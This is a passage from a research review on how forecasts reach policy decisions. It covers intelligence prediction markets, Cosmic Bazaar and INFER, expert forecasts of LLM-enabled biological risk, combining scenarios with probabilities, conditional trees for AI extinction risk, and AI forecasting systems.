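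The agencies made even less use of the tournaments won by Tetlock and Mellers's team. Paal reports in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making* that the team's best forecasts beat the agencies' internal market by about 34%, even though the market's traders could see classified information. The agencies circulated the team's training course, but none of the 25 interviewees knew of any attempt to include tournament forecasts in a finished report.

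### Was the market better than the analysts?

The main evidence for the market's accuracy is a comparison with traditional intelligence reports on 99 questions. The reports rarely gave numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The analysts also gave their own forecasts before and after reading. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the results. Lower Brier scores are better:

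| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| What the analysts thought the reports implied | 0.252 |
| The analysts' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| The analysts' own forecasts after reading | 0.150 |

The market was clearly more accurate than the analysts' interpretations of the reports, but not clearly more accurate than the analysts' own forecasts, which they made alone. Their interpretations also tended to resemble their own opinions, so Mandel argues that the comparison is weak evidence about the reports. He concludes that the market may still be useful but that nobody has shown it to be more accurate than traditional analysis.

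The comparison does show that the reports were so vague that ministers could infer very different probabilities from the same one. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two analysts answered, the probabilities they inferred from the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more.

### Why officials left the forecasts alone

Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' answers into five explanations. Most people gave more than one.

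| Explanation | Interviewees, out of 25 |
| --- | --- |
| Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, or no office was responsible for them | 15 |
| Decision-makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities | 14 |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 12 |
| The platforms were hard to use | 2 |
| People didn't trust methods they couldn't follow | 2 |

The top three are too close to rank. The answers came mainly from a question about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, which prompts people to talk about sponsors and budgets. Most interviewees already had some connection with forecasting projects, so they may have judged the forecasts more favourably than a typical official would.

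Several officials thought the questions were too narrow. One complained that supporters of forecasting concentrated on "asking things that can be measured" and made analysis more accurate without making it more useful. But a narrow question can be very useful if a decision depends on it. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, has asked government departments for questions such as when an important IT upgrade will actually work. That question is narrower than most about world politics, but a manager needs the answer to decide when to switch off the old system.

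The forecasts also came without reasons. One interviewee said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without knowing the reasoning behind it, and that neither the market nor the tournaments provided a systematic summary of that reasoning. Collecting explanations isn't enough, because a busy official needs someone to condense them into a paragraph. The public forecasting platform INFER and its successor collected 183,752 written explanations, about 450 for each question they published.

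Using the forecasts could also threaten analysts' standing. The market gave a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior one's, and it kept a record of who had been wrong. One interviewee could see why "mid-level bureaucrats" would be apprehensive about that. According to *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an Arc Digital article by a former British intelligence officer, Tetlock has suggested that US agencies stopped running tournaments because the results exposed how inaccurate experienced professionals were. This may be true, but it also flatters people who run tournaments. The market's history supports a more ordinary explanation, that no office was responsible for getting the market's forecasts into reports.

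Many interviewees thought a senior sponsor could fix this by asking to see the crowd's forecast in every briefing. Sixty percent also supported making analysts mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement, though others feared this would become a formality. Collecting forecasts needn't be very expensive. Paal reports that Norway's defence research establishment collected 465,673 predictions over three years for less than half the cost of employing one researcher for a year.

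### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

The British government launched a forecasting website, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). That is an average of only about eight forecasts each, and around 200 people took part regularly. They used public information to answer questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date. By early 2023 the site had 2,000 forecasters.

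Arc Digital notes that the site's results aren't public and that it was probably too early to judge the site's impact. So outsiders can't tell how accurate the forecasts are or whether a minister has acted on one.

The office that runs Cosmic Bazaar, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, also maintains a "yardstick" of probability words for British intelligence reports. According to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, analysts write "unlikely" or "probable" instead of a figure such as 55% because a number could make a judgement look too precise. Each term has an approximate numerical meaning, which should prevent the worst misunderstandings. Perry World House's *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022), based on interviews with American policymakers and analysts, recommends explicit percentages instead. Percentages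 seem better when a decision depends on the difference between two probabilities that the same word covers.

INFER was open to the public. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University, moved to the University of Maryland and then went to RAND, which renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024. In 2023 INFER and Cosmic Bazaar agreed to put the same questions about AI and other technologies to their separate crowds (INFER, 2023). RAND has since closed the platform. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions.

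RAND's review (2024) of the platform's work has a section on "Research Support and Impact", but nearly all the impact it describes was still to come, and the review doesn't name a decision that changed. One project asked forecasters whether China could make advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on computer chips. A researcher said the results "will help inform proposed policy actions" on American leadership in AI. Other forecasts were meant to create "better awareness among decision-makers".

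RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026) later compared the crowd's forecasts about these machines with those of an expert workshop and found the experts slightly more accurate. An official with access to both would have had little reason to prefer the crowd on this subject, although some of the forecasts were for 2030 and cannot be scored yet.

### A forecast of biological risk

Forecasts about AI and biology are a better test of whether probabilities can guide policy, because researchers tied them to specific safeguards. In its 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and top forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

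The researchers then described 13 things that AI models might be able to do. For each one, participants had to assume that a test in early 2026 had shown this ability, and forecast the risk again. They also considered what would happen if governments and companies introduced safeguards. These are some of the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

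| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to produce a particular virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and stop users from getting round the models' restrictions, and suppliers of synthetic genetic material would have to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove most of the added risk. The AI companies' part is demanding because a single company could undo it by publishing an equally capable model.

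This design suits policymakers because it lets them prepare a response before they know whether they will need it. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, years sooner than most participants expected, so policymakers already needed the response.

The experts' 0.3% already allowed for some chance that AI would pass the test. If the risk is 1.5% when AI passes, and AI passes with probability q, then that case contributes 1.5% × q to the overall risk. This can't exceed 0.3%, so q can't be more than 20%. A group's medians don't have to be consistent with each other, as one person's answers do, but the figures show that the experts gave a low probability to AI passing the test, which it did within months.

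*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, taken after AI had passed the test. Their median estimate of the risk was again 0.3%, when one might have expected it to rise towards 1.5%. The definition of the disaster was even broader this time, and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The participants were different, so they may simply have been less worried from the start. People may also overestimate how much a test result will change their minds when they have to imagine it. Either way, a government shouldn't treat the 1.5% as a forecast that automatically took effect when o3 passed the test.

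The later survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks, some with the internet alone and some with AI models as well.

| Novices who completed all three main tasks | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The results amount to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI. But forecasters clearly overestimated the AI group's results. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16%, while virologists predicted 40%. Experts had earlier underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. A policymaker who treated the test as a direct measure of danger would have missed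 the difference between test performance and practical help.

When participants learned the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

### When should a different probability change a decision?

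One of the officials interviewed by Samotin and colleagues said that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This is true of some decisions and false of others. An action that reduces a risk is worth its cost, on average, if:

(risk without the action − risk with the action) × loss > cost

Suppose an attack on an embassy would cost $50 million, and moving the staff out beforehand would prevent the whole loss. If moving them costs $5 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 10%, so the government should move them at 20% and at 40%. If it costs $15 million, the threshold is 30%, and the government should move them at 40% but not at 20%. The official can therefore ignore the difference between 20% and 40% in the first case, but doing so in the second would be a serious mistake.

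The same calculation works for the biological safeguards. The experts thought these would cut the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, that is worth $8.5 billion a year. But suppose officials aren't sure that AI has raised the risk to 1.25%, and assume that the safeguards would achieve nothing if it hasn't. The safeguards are then worth $8.5 billion multiplied by the chance that AI has raised the risk. With invented costs, the decision looks like this:

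| Annual cost of the safeguards | Chance needed to justify them | Should a change from 20% to 40% alter the decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 12% | No, they are worth it either way |
| $3 billion | 35% | Yes |
| $5 billion | 59% | No, they aren't worth it either way |

If the safeguards cost $1 billion, officials could introduce them without settling the probability. At $3 billion, a better forecast would be valuable because the safeguards would cost $1.3 billion a year more than they are worth if the chance is 20%, but would bring a net benefit of $0.4 billion if it is 40%.

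Officials also need to know how bad the epidemic might be. If it would cost $5 trillion, a chance of only 7% would justify spending $3 billion, so the spending would be justified whether the probability was 20% or 40%. Taleb's point about fat tails applies here too, because the forecast covers any epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

Forecasters rarely do this calculation for their readers, and they may not have the figures it requires. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* lists the steps by which an idea becomes a government decision and argues that most AI safety work stops after the first two, although officials eventually need specific options and a recommendation. Officials who receive a probability without costs have to work these out themselves.

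### Who has used forecasts about AI?

Forecasts have reached people who study AI policy. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* thanks the Forecasting Research Institute in its acknowledgements for helping to run a forecasting survey. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* brings together surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power, and concludes that the infrastructure for such forecasts is immature. Active Site asked for forecasts while its trial was under way, to help interpret the results.

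These uses are valuable as inputs to research, but a forecast can appear in the International AI Safety Report, an OECD paper or an AI company's safety document without changing what anyone does. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle similarly treats accuracy and making a difference to a decision-maker as separate tests of intelligence analysis, and finds neither perfect.

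Public examples of forecasts that changed a decision about AI are very hard to find. One reason may be that AI companies' safety frameworks generally depend on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, as when OpenAI raised its biological and chemical risk rating to "high". A company can test a model's abilities now, but has no such test for whether the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.3%. Forecasts could still help it decide where to set the threshold, or when to start work on safeguards that take a year to build.

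A successful forecast may leave little evidence that it succeeded. The security expert Juliette Kayyem, quoted in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, says that "the harm avoided" is the standard of success. But if safeguards work and no epidemic happens, that outcome would also be consistent with the danger having been exaggerated.

Officials could make a forecast's influence easier to detect by writing down, before they see it, what probability would lead them to act. A health ministry might record that it will pay for screening if the forecast is above 35%. If the forecast is 50% and the ministry pays, that is good evidence that the forecast influenced the decision. Active Site's survey did something similar by having participants say in advance how different results would change their estimates of the risk. Nobody asked officials to say in advance which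 estimates would change their policies.

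## How can scenarios and probabilities be combined?

Officials complained that forecasting questions were too narrow to be useful, while many of the harms that workshops list are too vague to check. In October 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed using each method to fix the other's problem. Planners would write scenarios to work out which futures matter, and forecasters would answer short-term questions chosen to show which of those futures is getting closer. The procedure has four steps:

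1. Planners write a few very different scenarios. They take each future as given and ask what must have happened to produce it, which they call backcasting.
2. They turn those earlier events into a "cluster" of questions that will resolve soon. A question passes the "clairvoyance test" if somebody who could really see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.
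3. Forecasters give each question a probability and keep updating it.
4. If the forecasts in a cluster all move the same way, policymakers reconsider their strategy. As questions resolve, analysts revise the scenarios and write new questions.

Scoblic and Tetlock illustrate this with four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, which range from "Triumphant" to "Imploding". Their questions for Triumphant China include whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. A forecast about the island would help the US Navy whatever it implied about 2050. But the growth question looks like a poor choice. China's economy had last grown that fast in 2010, so the answer would probably be "no" whichever scenario China was heading towards.

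Scenarios make up for the narrowness of forecasts. Forecasters can estimate the chance that a clash with the Chinese navy will kill two Americans by December. But policymakers want to know how much China will threaten American interests over decades, and nobody can define that precisely enough to score forecasts of it.

People who have imagined a scenario tend to see evidence for it, and the forecasts are meant to correct this bias. American intelligence analysts have had the same problem with their lists of warning signs, such as large troop movements. A precise question prevents later arguments about what counted as "large", and a varied cluster of questions makes it harder to put too much weight on one sign. Forecasters can also raise a probability before anything has happened, which gives policymakers an earlier warning.

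The weak point is the link between the questions and the scenarios. Scoblic and Tetlock say that, three to five years ahead, even the best forecasters do little better than guessing, so the questions have to be short-term. Somebody must judge what a "yes" answer in 2028 implies about a scenario set in 2050, and nobody can score that judgement for a long time.

### One branch of the chatbot wheel

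In the invented futures wheel about companion chatbots, one third-round consequence was that a school cuts its counsellor's hours because so few pupils come. Suppose a county education board wants to know whether this will happen. It decides to count the event as having happened if, between 2026 and the end of 2031, at least a quarter of its secondary schools cut counsellors' weekly hours by 20% or more and give low demand as a reason in their budget papers. The board starts with a probability of 10%.

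It then writes two indicator questions:

- Will pupils book fewer visits? This resolves "yes" if the board's annual return, published by 30 September 2028, shows at least 15% fewer self-booked visits per 100 pupils in 2027–28 than in 2025–26. Only schools that haven't cut counsellors' hours count, because a cut would itself reduce visits. If the board publishes no return by that date, the question is void.
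- Will pupils turn to chatbots first? This resolves "yes" if at least 30% of pupils aged 13 to 17 choose "a chatbot" in the board's spring 2028 survey, when asked whom or what they would tell first about a serious worry. If fewer than 1,000 pupils answer, the question is void.

For each question, the board needs the chance of a "yes" if the cuts are coming and the chance if they aren't. The numbers here are illustrative.

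| Indicator | "Yes" if cuts are coming | "Yes" if they aren't | Chance of cuts after "yes" | Chance of cuts after "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer visits | 60% | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| Chatbots first | 80% | 50% | 15% | 4% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of cuts (C) once the board knows that visits have fallen (V):

P(C | V) = P(V | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(V | C) × P(C) + P(V | not C) × P(not C)]

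If the 2028 return shows an 18% fall in visits, the chance of cuts rises from 10% to 31%. The calculation is (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.9), or 0.06 ÷ 0.195.

A good indicator has to be much more likely in one future than in the others. A planner who imagined only the future with cuts would probably prefer the question about chatbots, because it is more likely than the other question to get a "yes" in that future. But pupils may well turn to chatbots first even where counsellors are busy, perhaps because the chatbots refer them to a counsellor.

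The board can update its estimate of the chance of cuts before the return arrives. Its numbers imply a 19.5% chance that visits will fall by enough. If early figures lead forecasters to raise that to 50%, the chance of cuts becomes about 18%, halfway between 31% and 5%.

If both indicators occur, multiplying the strength of the evidence from each gives a probability of 42%. That is too high if visits fell because pupils were confiding in chatbots instead, since the board would be counting much of the same evidence twice. The board would need to estimate how likely the two indicators are to occur together.

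The result also depends heavily on the assumed 15% chance that visits would fall without later cuts. Visits might fall for another reason, such as a popular new telephone helpline. If that chance is 40%, the same 18% drop in visits raises the chance of cuts only to 14%. A board that had agreed to protect counsellors' budgets when the chance of cuts exceeded 25% would act under the 15% assumption but not under the 40% one. The board could check its assumption against other counties where visits had fallen, but people who forecast an AI catastrophe have no comparable cases to check.

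### Foretell

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version of the proposal in a pilot project called Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) started with two uncertainties, whether tensions between the US and China would rise and whether the American AI industry would boom. They combined these into three scenarios for 2025 and left out a fourth, with calmer relations and a declining industry, which they judged unlikely after consulting experts.

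CSET's Foretell project broke each scenario into "predictors", which are trends such as rising tensions, and chose measurable quantities for each one. According to *Introducing Foretell*, each predictor needed several quantities because no single one captures it, and people had to be able to track them over the next three to 18 months. Foretell's roughly 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, then saw the past figures and forecast the future ones.

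To find forecasts that departed from the existing trend, Page and colleagues took the gap between the crowd's forecast and a projection from past data, then divided it by the range of values expected from that data. For trade between the US and China in 2021, the crowd's forecast was $142 billion below the projection and the range was $156 billion, so the departure was 0.9. Averaging this with the figures for visas, American opinion of China and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace gave a score of 0.6 for rising tensions. The score would have been 0.8 if trade had been given half the weight and the incursions a tenth.

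Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely. But by far the largest departure, 5.2, was in remote jobs for software engineers, and growth in remote work was a predictor of the scenario in which tensions ease. They marked each trend only as fitting a scenario or not, so their method can't show how to weigh one very strong sign against several weak ones. That would require the probability of each trend under each scenario, as in the example of the school counsellors. They sensibly declined to calculate an overall score for each scenario, because with so few predictors it would have magnified their errors.

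In an early check, CSET compared the crowd's forecasts with projections from past data on the 16 questions of this kind that had resolved. CSET's blog listed the post in March 2021 under the title "Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results". This is encouraging for the forecasts, but the check didn't test whether trade or visa figures indicated which scenario was coming. Since 2025 is over, researchers could now test that by asking judges who haven't seen the forecasts which scenario the year most resembled.

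Indicators can be useful even without a reliable link to a scenario, because they help people find out where they disagree. Page and colleagues point out that two policymakers may disagree about whether a scenario is coming but agree on what to do if it is. *Forecasting the Future of the DOD-Silicon Valley Relationship* describes how CSET used Foretell in this way in 2021, on a dispute about where that relationship was heading.

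### Conditional trees for AI risk

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked for the probabilities that Foretell left out. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might happen on the way to some outcome, with an estimate of how much each event would raise or lower the chance of that outcome. Here the outcome was AI-caused human extinction by 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change the interviewee's estimate, usually one for each of three dates before 2100. Staff then turned the answers into 75 questions. One interviewee described a warning in which AI leaves many people "locked out of control of their own destiny". The resulting question lists specific ways this could happen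 by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose a shorter list, using those answers and a separate screening by colleagues who knew the worried experts' views. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question on the shorter list. Each question got a score for how informative its answer would be, with 100% meaning that the answer would settle whether extinction will happen.

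Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites, but still not very informative. The question about people being locked out scored 3.6%, mostly because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that person, the average score would have been about 0.5%. The interview questions as a group would still have been much more informative than the popular ones, but the comparison favored them because nobody had written the popular questions to be informative about extinction.

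The two groups also disagreed about what some events would mean. One question was whether, in 2070, the world would still lack an AGI that met several tests of safety and ability. Eleven worried experts each answered some of the questions, and this one was the most informative for them. A "yes" would make them about one and a half times as worried on average, but it would make superforecasters slightly less worried, perhaps because they would take the absence of a safe AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all. A government watching this indicator would have to choose between these interpretations before it could tell whether a "yes" was cause for alarm.

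To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the researchers had seven superforecasters estimate the risk under all 16 combinations of four events. Their average estimate would be 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened and 0.3 times that level if none did. The starting level had risen from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94% several months later, mainly because one person went from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in between or the exercise of thinking through scenarios may have caused the change. The second explanation would fit Tetlock's experiments with scenarios.

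Nobody can test the links in these trees yet, because most of the questions resolve in 2030 or later. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants again once the questions resolve, to see whether their estimates change as they said they would. The estimates might not, since the later survey on epidemic risk didn't show the rise that biosecurity experts had led readers to expect. Even if the estimates do change as predicted, that won't show that the changes are justified. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, which are a much better test of whether the method works.

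RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus have combined the two approaches. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, who call the approach exploratory, recommend breaking scenarios into drivers and then into observable signals, writing questions about the signals, and keeping the most informative questions. The team then feeds forecasters' probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios, and if an answer is surprising, it re-examines how it broke the scenario down. Agachi and colleagues also advise timing briefings to fit the policy calendar, which might help with the problem of foresight arriving too late.

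### What AI forecasters change

The time that forecasting takes has been a serious obstacle. The 11 teams in the study by Zhou and colleagues listed about 200 risks. Two indicators for each risk would make about 400 questions, and at 20 minutes a question, every forecaster would need more than three working weeks. An AI system could draft and forecast the questions in far less time, and repeat the forecasts every week. People would still have to check the wording and whether anyone publishes the figures that the questions depend on.

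AI forecasters have caught up with the best humans on ordinary questions, but combining scenarios with forecasts also requires answering conditional questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year before November 2026, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and didn't seem to fully understand the idea of a conditional. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. The institute expects better measurements within a few months.

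AI systems can also give probabilities that contradict each other, because they usually answer each question separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. In the school example, a system might put the chance of a large fall in visits at 40% when its other answers imply 19.5%. Such contradictions are easy to detect automatically and show where an estimate needs more work, but probabilities can be consistent and still be wrong.

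A conditional forecast is not enough for choosing a policy. Suppose that counties tend to ban companion chatbots when many pupils are already in distress. A forecaster could then correctly predict that distress will be higher in counties with a ban, even if the bans help. A warning sign only has to correlate with the harm, but a ministry considering a ban needs to know what effect it would have.

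One possible solution is to include other differences between the counties, such as earlier levels of distress. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to consider but not for an AI system. To find out whether AI can answer such causal questions, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, but they can't rerun events in a real county. Skill at the game may not carry over to questions about schools, but the test should at least show whether a system confuses the two kinds of question.

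Another problem with long-run forecasts about AI is that forecasters keep underestimating its progress. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI did solve one. Errors like this would make every scenario that depends on rapid progress look further away than it is.

### Closing the discussion too early

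Many people in foresight would rather not use probabilities. In *From Prediction to Foresight*, Pérez-Ortiz (2024) argues that predictions "close off the future" when policymakers should be asking which future they want. She also warns that a forecast can be self-fulfilling. If a school's managers read that counsellors' hours will probably be cut, they may stop replacing counsellors who leave. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, for instance if the school's board reads it and protects the budget.

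A group that sees "3%" beside an idea may drop it before anybody has worked out what would follow. This risk seems real, although it rests on argument rather than experimental evidence. The simplest precaution is to finish the futures wheel before anyone sees a forecast, much as some workshop participants wanted to write down their own ideas before consulting an AI. Probabilities can also help keep an idea under discussion. Under the rule of unanimity, one objection removes a consequence from the wheel, whereas a forecaster who doubts it can give it 5% and leave it there.

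Indicators can also end up measuring what is easy to measure instead of the original worry. One expert interviewed for the conditional trees worried that small groups could obtain the technology to make a virus capable of wiping out humanity. The finished question is whether enough specialists will agree by 2030 that someone could probably make such a virus cheaply *within the next 70 years*. That is easier to settle but much less alarming. The school board has the same problem, because it can count visits to counsellors but not the pupils who needed help and told nobody. A question writer could reduce the problem by showing the finished question to the person who raised the worry and asking what a "yes" would leave out.

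No published trial seems to compare combining scenarios and forecasts with using either alone. RAND's study of Chinese lithography compared an expert workshop with a forecasting crowd but didn't test a method that used both. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, sensibly recommend adding forecasts to established methods such as scenario planning, but they don't test whether this helps.

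A trial could randomly assign policy teams to use scenarios, forecasts or both, and give every team the same budget and the same decision to make. The budgets would need to be equal because a team that pays for both a workshop and a forecasting panel should do better than a team that pays for only one, even if linking the two adds nothing. The trial would also have to focus on harms that could appear within two or three years, so that the researchers could check both the forecasts and the links between indicators and scenarios.
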